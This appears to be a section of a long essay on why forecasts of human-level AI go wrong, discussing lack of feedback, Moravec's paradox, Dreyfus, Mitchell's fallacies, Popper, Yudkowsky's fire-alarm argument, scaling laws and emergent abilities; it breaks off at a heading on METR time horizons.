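### Splitting the question and averaging the answers

Experts can partly overcome the lack of feedback by splitting a long-range question into parts. They can forecast how quickly chips will get cheaper, how much companies will spend on training, or how the next models will score, and soon learn how accurate they were. When Steinhardt reviewed his forecast for the MATH benchmark, he could see which source of improvement he had left out.

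But forecasters get no such feedback on how benchmark scores relate to human-level AI. Someone could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still not know which scores would amount to it. This is why the benchmark results in AI Digest's 2025 survey did little to settle when HLMI will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala also recommend that experts turn their criteria into a simple model and use it to make the prediction. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with human judges. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the judges in 8, and the rest showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. However, a reliable formula requires many similar past cases, which forecasters of human-level AI don't have. A model can still make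 their assumptions consistent and open to criticism.

Averaging forecasts is easier and probably helps at long range. Tetlock and colleagues found that averaged forecasts were more accurate than the typical individual's, with the largest benefit at 25 years. At that range, a simple average did slightly better than a method designed to combine different people's knowledge. They suggest this is because the forecasters disagreed mainly because of random error, which averaging reduces.

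Averaging forecasts does not remove the errors that forecasters share, however. The AI Impacts surveys' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Random disagreement among hundreds of researchers is very unlikely to explain this shift. The researchers were probably reacting to the same new models, and the average doesn't show whether they had been too cautious in 2022 or were overreacting in 2023.

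Surveying the same people repeatedly can give them some of the feedback they lack. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could see that GPT-5.2 had already matched their 2030 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro. This should help them with the next benchmark question, but they still have to judge for themselves how much it should change their forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### From short questions to long ones

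These remedies work best if skill learned on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, a later series of tournaments, provides some evidence about skill on short-term questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the best forecasters had benefited from training in probability and working in teams, and had spent more time updating their forecasts.

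Superforecasters were also skilled at forecasting at least a year ahead. According to Muehlhauser, they were about as good at picking the more likely outcome 375 days before a question closed as they were 125 days before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at 375 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods. But most of the project's forecasts covered one to six months, so extending the result to thirty years is very speculative. The 2022 tournament doesn't support extending it either, since short-run accuracy had almost no relationship to views on long-run risk.

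Forecasters may even learn bad habits from short-term questions, although the feedback is quick and clear. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next few months but may be bad advice for the next few decades. He also gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening. If that is the chance each year, there is a 67% chance of getting through 20 years without one. As long as none happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a better Brier score than one who correctly says 2%.

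Long-range questions also require forecasters to compound probabilities, which short-range ones don't. An event with a steady 10% chance of happening every five years has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most of Tetlock and colleagues' forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this rule implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. Forecasters can check for this mistake without waiting for the outcome, but the rule needs adjusting for AI because the chance of a breakthrough may change from one period to the next.

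Sempere mentions that forecasters could also get quicker feedback by predicting what a different group will forecast in a year. They would soon find out whether they were right about the group's opinion, but the group could still be wrong about AI.

### Scatter without a direction

Lack of feedback is a good explanation for why predictions of human-level AI are so scattered. Two researchers can disagree by fifty years about the date for their whole careers without either being proved wrong. Lack of feedback also helps explain why researchers' answers change with the wording of the question, since most have never had to test and refine a date.

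Lack of feedback can't explain why forecasts err in a particular direction, because an uncorrected mistake can last for a long time whether the date is too early or too late. The argument also overlooks that researchers can learn when a predicted date passes without human-level AI, as the founders' dates did. This corrects only dates that are too early, since there is no such correction for a late date until human-level AI arrives. Researchers who learned only from expired dates might therefore become too cautious, which may partly explain why later forecasters were slow to expect progress. It can't explain why so many of the founders were too hopeful, since they had no failed predictions to learn from.

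## Misjudging which tasks are hard for machines

Forecasts are too early for some tasks and too late for others, and lack of feedback can't explain this pattern. One popular explanation is that forecasters judge how hard a task will be for a machine by how hard it is for a person. If so, their forecasts should be too early for things people do without thinking, such as recognising a friend, and too late for things people find difficult, such as competition mathematics.

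The founders of AI had some excuse for this mistake, because computers were already doing calculations that had once required highly trained people, and reading an English sentence looked simple by comparison. Claude Shannon had already seen the problem by 1961, when he said in remarks that Muehlhauser reprints that long numerical calculations were easy for computers, while pattern recognition, judgement and insight were "unusually difficult and cumbersome".

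### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term *first-step fallacy* for the belief that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to the goal. Hubert Dreyfus made this fallacy central to his criticism of AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he objected that by this reasoning the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

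His model case was machine translation. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, a program that replaced words one at a time with their equivalents in another language. Researchers solved many other problems in their first year, and a lot of them came to believe they would soon have a working translator. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research. Programs still couldn't use context to choose between the possible meanings of a word, or find the one structure a human reader would see in a sentence. By 1963 Oettinger himself thought the outlook for high-quality automatic translation was "grim".

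Bar-Hillel argued that the researchers had solved the easy problems first, and that the "few" remaining were the hard ones. Anyone who judged progress by the share of problems solved would have thought the work was nearly finished.

Computers can now translate, but they use a different method. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists translation among the tasks made possible by deep neural networks, which learn from huge collections of examples. Dreyfus was therefore right that better dictionaries wouldn't lead to good translation. His argument is less useful to forecasters, because some early methods do eventually succeed, and it is hard to tell at the time which ones will keep improving.

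### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Dreyfus thought researchers went wrong by treating intelligence as a single scale, and so took success at draughts as a sign that machines would succeed at conversation. He divided intelligent activities into four kinds and judged how far digital computers could go with each.

| Kind of task | His examples | His verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
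| Simple association | Word-for-word translation, mazes | Programmable | Programs could already do it |
| Everyday tasks that depend on context | Full translation, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Totally intractable | Neural networks translate and recognise objects |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, basic logic | Programmable | Programs had already succeeded |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, advanced proofs | Possible only to a small extent | Programs beat the best chess and Go players |

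Dreyfus's account of the field in 1965 was accurate. Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, but in 1960 the program he had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice. Muehlhauser, who expected to side with Dreyfus's critics until he read the report, found it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus's forecasts in the table were much less accurate. He concluded that "the boundary is near", and machines have since crossed it in both of the areas where he expected little or no progress.

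Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by pointing out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the time. This defence works fairly well for translation and pattern recognition. Dreyfus approved of Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a machine in which no single component has a simple, easily described function, which describes a neural network well. But neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, while Dreyfus wrote that progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort".

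The defence is weaker for chess. Dreyfus studied a transcript of a player thinking aloud, who noticed an undefended rook and only then began working through possible moves. He argued that people rely on a background awareness of the whole board to find the places worth examining. A program without it would have to check every line of play, and the number of lines grows exponentially. Programs became champions anyway, largely by searching vast numbers of positions, which was close to the approach Dreyfus had said would fail.

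In 1967, two years after writing that no program could play even amateur chess, Hubert Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack VI, a program written by Richard Greenblatt. The loss was embarrassing, but it is poor evidence of how good the program was. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), a chess coach's analysis of the moves, concludes that Dreyfus, who called himself a rank amateur, was a beginner.

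According to Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Dreyfus also claimed that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was a hostile critic and may have simplified the argument. If he reported it fairly, it was another failed prediction, because robots have since played ping-pong.

### Chess and mathematics as signs of intelligence

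Many early AI researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. They could have noticed that some brilliant chess players are unremarkable at everything else, and that some brilliant people play chess badly. Garry Kasparov made a similar assumption in 1989, when he said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays, which he thought no computer could do. Eight years later, a computer that could only play chess beat him.

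The optimists and Dreyfus both wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play chess the way people do. The optimists concluded from this that a champion program would have general intelligence, and Dreyfus that no program would become champion.

Forecasts about mathematics suggest that this assumption persisted. The researchers who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than people five years before AI could prove theorems worthy of top journals. This order is impossible, since proving theorems is one of those tasks, but it suggests they thought advanced mathematics would need something close to general intelligence.

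When Ajeya Cotra reviewed her forecasts in August 2026, AI had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party. Very few adults could solve even one Olympiad problem, but most can plan a party, which takes much the same skills as ordinary office work, such as comparing suppliers, keeping to a budget and dealing with people who change their minds.

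### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known statement of this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Marvin Minsky's shorter version was "easy things are hard".

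Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, and natural selection had built large, very efficient parts of the brain for doing so. He guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old. People see and move so well that they don't notice how much work it involves, while reasoning feels difficult because they are still bad at it.

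In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) accepts part of this but points out that a skill's age alone isn't enough to make it hard for machines. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. He suggests that a skill must also have made a large difference to survival or reproduction, so that natural selection would keep improving it.

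Erdil also doubts that evolution could have stored its experience directly in the brain. The human genome contains a few hundred megabytes of information, and he estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. So evolution could only have shaped the brain's general design and the way it learns, and each person has to learn the details.

Erdil's most useful addition is an explanation of why people misjudge difficulty. He thinks we call a task hard when the best performers are far better than the typical person. Nearly everyone can walk across a crowded room, so it seems easy, while very few people play chess well. But people may be equally good at walking only because natural selection has refined it for so long. If so, machines should master a task sooner when there is a large gap between typical and outstanding people who have had the same amount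 of training. Erdil warns that this rule doesn't always work, but a forecaster could at least measure the gap.

### Does the paradox predict anything?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has properly tested the paradox. Such a test would compare how hard each task in a fair sample is for people and for machines. Narayanan thinks the paradox looks true only because of which tasks researchers find interesting.

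Suppose that how hard a task is for people has no connection with how hard it is for machines. Among 100 tasks, we might then find 25 that are easy for both, 25 hard for both, 25 hard only for people and 25 hard only for machines. Nobody writes papers about tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and few serious researchers work on tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting share prices. If we discard those two groups, every remaining task is hard for either people or machines but not both, so tasks that are easy for people seem to be hard for machines as a rule, and vice versa.

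This is a strong objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It counts less against the weaker claim that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, because in this example it is no guide at all. It also doesn't explain why perception and movement in particular were so hard for machines for so long.

The 2016 survey is a rough test, because the researchers made their forecasts before they knew the results. They expected AI to fold laundry about three decades before it matched the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition. Anyone who had applied Moravec's book, which was then almost thirty years old, would have reversed the order. That would have been more accurate, since laundry folding was overdue by 2023 and mathematics has advanced much faster than the researchers expected.

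The paradox would have been a worse guide to other tasks in the survey. AI transcribed speech four or five years earlier than expected, even though hearing is an ancient skill. StarCraft is an intellectual game that few people play well, but AI took longer than expected to beat the best players. In this small sample, the paradox is a better guide than ranking tasks by how hard people find them, but it is not reliable.

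Erdil has also published testable predictions. He expected AI to take over four kinds of work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, arts that need no physical skill (such as novel writing), and parts of senior management. He expected AI to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Progress in mathematics since then fits his list. However, he published it on 27 December 2024, days after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored far higher on FrontierMath than any earlier model, so mathematics was a fairly safe choice. Plumbing will be a better test, since the paradox could fail if robots improve suddenly.

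Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until around 2012, when deep learning suddenly made object recognition much better. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but lacked the computing power to use them. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to rely on robotics staying difficult. Moravec's defenders could reply that this history fits another version of his claim, that perception needs far more computation than reasoning does. Even so, the paradox gave forecasters no way to predict when computers would be powerful enough for vision.

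### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames four fallacies for AI's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment. She wrote in 2021, so we can compare her examples with what AI has done since.

The belief that "narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence" is the first-step fallacy again. One of Mitchell's examples is a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". Later language models learned to write working code, pass professional exams and solve Olympiad problems, so GPT-3 now looks much more like a real step than the mechanical dictionary did. Nobody knows whether this path leads to human-level AI, but someone who dismissed GPT-3 as a false first step would have failed to predict most of the next five years of progress.

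Mitchell rejects the assumption that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard". She argues that the opposite is closer to the truth, and the contrast between the Olympiad and the birthday party supports her. But her examples of the hardest challenges for machines include carrying on a conversation, and ChatGPT came out the following year. She also criticises the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon afterwards, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. AI can now do some one-second tasks, such as recognising objects, and some that take gifted students hours. The time a person needs for a task therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

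The phrase "the lure of wishful mnemonics" comes from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then fooled themselves. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood anything. Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks. When programs beat people on tests of "reading comprehension", journalists reported that computers read better than humans, but the programs could do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. The warning has held up well. The name SWE-bench suggests a test of software engineering, but its problems are individual repairs to existing programs. Models had also seen some of the problems during training, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a model can do 80% of a programmer's job.

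Mitchell questions the assumption that "intelligence is all in the brain." She cites research suggesting that abstract ideas depend on bodily experience, and that emotions are part of what makes intelligence possible. The Olympiad results count against a strong version of this view, because the models that achieved them have no bodies. Its supporters could answer that the models learned from text written by people who have bodies. Mitchell claims only that it is "not at all clear" that intelligence can be separated from these other traits, and success in mathematics doesn't settle whether it can.

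Mitchell presents all four fallacies as causes of overconfidence. Her opening example is self-driving cars, which newspapers and carmakers had promised for 2020. Those forecasts were several years too early, which is a smaller mistake than predicting something impossible. In January 2026, Narayanan wrote that driverless cars and trucks were on the roads and that the cars were already much safer than human drivers. Believing that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines can also make forecasters too cautious, as it probably did for mathematics in 2016.

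### Test scores and useful work

Benchmarks need tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. Narayanan suggests that automatic marking may also partly explain which tasks AI gets better at. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each one immediately, but nobody can quickly and accurately mark millions of legal arguments. If he is right, benchmarks overrepresent the tasks that AI learns fastest, and AI will tend to score well on them before it performs equally well in messier jobs.

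This explains the Olympiad and the birthday party better than evolution does, since mathematics and party planning are recent inventions. An Olympiad problem contains all the information needed to solve it, and an expert can check the proof. Someone planning a party has to find out what the parents want and decide what to do if the venue doesn't reply, and may not discover a mistake until the guests arrive.

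Long jobs also allow errors to build up. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a system gets each one right 90% of the time. If nobody corrects its mistakes, it will complete the job only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The system would still score 90% on a benchmark that tested the steps separately. It could save a lot of time if a person checked each step, so its usefulness depends on how easy its mistakes are to spot.

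Usefulness sometimes grows faster than test scores. During 2025, the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that the best model left unsolved fell by about a third, while the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because some customers are only experimenting and the companies sell more than programming tools. But someone who judged the year by that benchmark alone would have greatly underestimated how much more people were willing to pay for AI.

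Machines can also gain an ability long before it changes how people work. Narayanan notes that factories took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and that Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. A forecast of what machines can do may therefore be right even if a forecast about jobs based on it is decades too early.

### The AI effect

Once a machine can do a task, people often stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. This is known as the *AI effect*. Dreyfus provided an early example in 1965, when he discussed programs that imitated how investment bankers choose shares. He said they had no bearing on AI because they merely showed that this part of the job was simple enough to reduce to rules.

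Some definitions of intelligence make the effect unavoidable. Paul Armer, whom Dreyfus quotes, wanted researchers to aim for tasks that only humans could do at the time, which were "therefore incontestably 'thinking'". By that reasoning, a task is no longer incontestably thinking once a machine can do it.

AI researchers can fairly complain that sceptics who keep changing the test can never be proved wrong. The usual reply is that the original tests measured abilities that accompany intelligence in people but not necessarily in machines. This seems right about chess. Kasparov had said in advance what else a champion program should be able to do, and the first one could do none of it. The reply is less convincing for language models, because the same model can write an essay, fix a program and solve a mathematics problem.

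The AI effect can also distort forecasts. It may partly explain why researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave future dates for tasks that AI could already do, such as playing poker at a top level. A forecaster who raises the standard after every success will think human-level AI is a long way off however quickly machines improve. Fixing the criteria in advance prevents this but commits everyone to the original test, even if it turns out to be as poor a proxy as chess was.

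## Whether discoveries and trends in AI can be predicted

A forecaster who knew exactly which tasks were hard for today's machines could still be wrong about the next ten years, because somebody might invent a better kind of machine. Dreyfus described the programs of 1965 accurately, but neural networks later did much of what he thought digital computers couldn't. Some people conclude that long-range forecasts of AI are hopeless because they depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. Others answer that AI has improved along smooth trends for years, however surprising the individual discoveries were, and that forecasters can extend those trends.

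### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that nobody can predict discoveries. He was attacking *historicism*, his name for theories such as Marxism that claim to have found scientific laws of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
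2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of human history.
4. So no scientific theory of history can support such predictions.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Popper's short defence was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it. He accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had already proved in separate work that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. He published that work only in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

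Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that we don't have yet, then of course we don't have it. A professor could equally tell a class that they won't know some of the exam answers because nobody can know the answers they don't know, but this doesn't show that there are any such answers. The article grants that history is full of knowledge nobody anticipated, and that this will probably continue. But that conclusion rests on experience, which might also show that some discoveries are easier to anticipate than others.

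A more useful reply, which the article mentions but doesn't pursue, is that people can predict an invention without knowing how to build it, as some did with television early in the twentieth century. Popper's premise concerns the content of a discovery, while an AI forecast usually concerns only its effect and date. Forecasters could estimate the chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 without knowing how the successful model would work. Not knowing makes the forecast harder, because they can't list the remaining steps, but it doesn't make the forecast contradictory.

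Popper also accepted conditional predictions, but he thought science could make long-range unconditional predictions only about systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system meets these conditions. AI research doesn't, so Popper would probably have called "human-level AI by 2045" a prophecy. He would have had less reason to object to a conditional prediction, such as how much a model will improve if its developers use ten times as much computing power.

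### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala made a more practical distinction between *grind*, which is progress through hard work and money, and *insight*, which is progress through unexpected new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Project managers can often estimate how long a project will take, at least when they aren't doing the work themselves. Release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely wildly wrong.

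Insight is much harder to predict. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. Predicting an insight in AI is harder still, because researchers who are missing one don't know what it is, while mathematicians at least know what they are trying to prove.

A forecast that treats AI as grind therefore needs an argument that no insight is missing. Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasts had no such argument, especially those they called "Moore's law hence AI". These predict human-level AI for the year when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. They thought the work on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer, was one of the few exceptions and made a convincing case that only grind was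 needed.

Several independent routes to AI would shorten the expected wait. If AI required a single insight that researchers had a 2% chance of finding each year, the average wait would be 50 years. If any one of five such insights were enough, the yearly chance would rise to almost 10% (1 − 0.98⁵) and the average wait would fall to about ten years. But forecasters would need good grounds for believing that each of the five routes could lead to AI.

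It is also hard to tell in advance whether a problem needs steady work or a new idea. Computer vision mostly needed faster computers, though for decades it seemed to need a new idea.

### No fire alarm

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that even experts may see no clear sign that a breakthrough is close. He began with a 1968 experiment in which students completed a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing. In later versions, 75% of students responded when alone, but only 10% did when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

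In Yudkowsky's view, people in a group are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes it acceptable to leave. He thinks no event before AGI will do the same for AI, because people will always be able to explain each warning sign away. He supports this with three historical cases:

- In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later.
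- In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine".
- In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he ran the first one.

Yudkowsky suggests that a forecast of "fifty years" often just means the forecaster doesn't see how to do it, which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Progress also depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts aren't on that team. Researchers also tend to judge the future by how hard their work is with today's tools, which can improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

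*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when asked what he meant, he said 10%. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Wright made his remark once, in private, during years of work on the problem. Rutherford's dismissal provoked the physicist Leo Szilard into thinking of the chain reaction, which helped prove Rutherford wrong.

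Some readers of the reply defended Yudkowsky. One argued that Fermi's exact number hardly matters, because he evidently lacked most of the information he needed to tell whether a chain reaction was possible. Fermi could still have been well calibrated. Another reader seems right that Rutherford could not have expected his remark to inspire Szilard, so the story makes technology look less predictable.

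The bigger problem is that Yudkowsky chose the cases because they were surprising. A third reader replied that even selected cases show a minimum rate of surprise, since if flight and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important technologies, at least 2% of them took almost everyone by surprise. But 2% is low, and the public missed the signs of the atomic bomb partly because governments kept the work secret. AI companies publish less than they used to, but they sell their models to anyone, so outsiders can see much more of their work than the public could see of the bomb project. An advance that a company kept for its own use would be more like the bomb.

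Even an ideal forecaster would sometimes predict a long wait just before a breakthrough, as Wright did with his "fifty years". One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared a breakthrough to rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If powered flight had had the same chance of arriving each year and an average wait of fifty years, there would still have been about a 4% chance of it arriving within two. Someone who searched through hundreds of such reasonable forecasts would find several that looked ridiculous soon afterwards. The cases therefore show that a lack of visible signs is weak evidence of a long wait, but not that experts' dates are usually too late.

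### The two-year question

Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which most of the speakers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do in the next two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%.

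A few months later, a paper reported scores of up to 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2017, the Winograd forecast had about a year left. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported a score of 90.1%, so the forecaster seems to have been narrowly right.

Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who knows what AI can't do in ten years should easily be able to say what it can't do in two. This doesn't always follow, because averages and totals can be easier to predict than single events, even further ahead. A forecaster can predict that London will be warmer next July than next January without knowing whether it will rain there in two weeks. It is still fair to criticize the panel for its silence, since its members had spoken confidently about AGI without having more specific forecasts ready.

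Grace (2021) doubts that people need a fire alarm to act. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an actual fire alarm rang, but people sitting with actors who ignored it stayed in the room. Grace expects concern about a danger to grow as evidence builds and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early.

Opinion among AI researchers since 2017 fits her account fairly well. The year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey, though no single event settled the matter. Yudkowsky expected researchers to say that AGI was 15 years away only once the signs were blatant. The 2024 respondents put HLMI 18 years away, and he would probably say that the signs are now blatant.

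He was right that people would keep disagreeing about the signs. He thought leading scientists would be convinced by, among other things, an AI that seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and he treated such an AI as AGI. Many people think ChatGPT passed that test in 2022, but they still disagree about how far away AGI is.

### Many small discoveries

A field can have a predictable rate of progress even if nobody can predict its individual discoveries. Suppose 100 independent research projects each have an even chance of producing a small improvement this year. The expected number of successes is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so a forecaster can be almost certain that the total will be between 35 and 65 without knowing which projects will succeed.

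This works only if the projects are independent and the improvements are of similar size. If one project contributes as much as all the others combined, the total will jump when it succeeds. Much of the disagreement about forecasting AI is about which of these descriptions fits the field.

Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, the ultimate example of grind. It averages the work of many engineers in many fields. The researchers surveyed in 2016 likewise predicted how many tasks AI would achieve by 2023 better than they predicted which ones, though one correct total could easily be luck.

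A trend can be smooth for decades without being a law of nature. Popper thought this distinction was crucial, because a scientific law holds everywhere, while a trend depends on conditions that can change. Armstrong and Sotala suggest looking for those conditions by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The economist Robin Hanson's model, which used the dates of past technological revolutions to predict another one, did much worse on this test because it conflicted with many plausible beliefs about how societies develop.

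Applying this check to AI would show that many trends depend on money. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown quickly because companies have chosen to spend more on it, and they could stop.

### Scaling laws

The best evidence that AI progress can be smooth comes from *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Its error, called the *loss*, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

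Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the training compute, *C*, if developers choose the size of the model well and have enough data:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^α

*C*₀ is a constant, and α was about 0.05. Multiplying the compute by ten therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%.

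Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which means it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5% (e⁻³). Each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. With ten times as much compute, the loss would fall to 2.67 and the typical probability would rise to 6.9%. With a hundred times as much, the loss would be 2.38 and the probability 9.2%. Halving the loss to 1.5 would take about a million times the original compute (2²⁰).

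Even a perfect model couldn't always guess the next word, so the formula can't hold indefinitely. Later versions include a minimum loss that no amount of compute can remove. Developers can still use scaling laws to make forecasts within the range they have tested. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws among the few inputs to AI forecasts that provide real information about the future.

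These are conditional predictions, as Popper wanted. They describe what will happen to the loss if someone trains a larger model in a certain way. Someone who wants a date must also predict when that model will be trained. They must then work out what a model with that loss will be able to do, which is much harder.

### Smooth errors and sudden jumps

A steady fall in a model's error can cause a sudden jump in its score on a task. The table shows how this happens when a task has ten independent steps and the model must get all of them right.

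| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% barely changes its success rate on the whole task, but raising it from 90% to 99% increases that rate from 35% to 90%. Someone who recorded only completed tasks might think the model had learned nothing for a long time and then suddenly acquired the ability to do the task.

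*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected many such jumps. It called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply in the larger versions.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that apparent jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. They found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, the jumps became smooth curves. They also showed that small test sets can hide early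 progress, since a model that completes 0.1% of tasks has about an 80% chance of scoring zero on a 200-question test.

The jumps can still matter in practice, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a single wrong digit, and a program that almost works may be useless. Schaeffer and colleagues' result suggests that forecasters may be able to see a jump coming if they measure progress on the separate steps. Measuring the steps won't help if a task depends on one that smaller models can't do at all.

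Later attempts to predict scores have had mixed results. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute to predict its success rate on most of the problems in a programming test, and the predictions were mostly good. But OpenAI's report on GPT-4 also describes a reasoning task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

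Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, tested this method on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. When he extended the trend across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions of the average score were off by 6 percentage points on average. As with the 100 research projects, individual results were much harder to predict than the overall result, and the average error for a single task was 18 points.

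Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict sudden jumps in ability in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used this to estimate when it would appear without the extra training. In some cases they could predict a jump in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That range is useful to a company planning its next model but far too short for predicting human-level AI.

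### METR's time horizons

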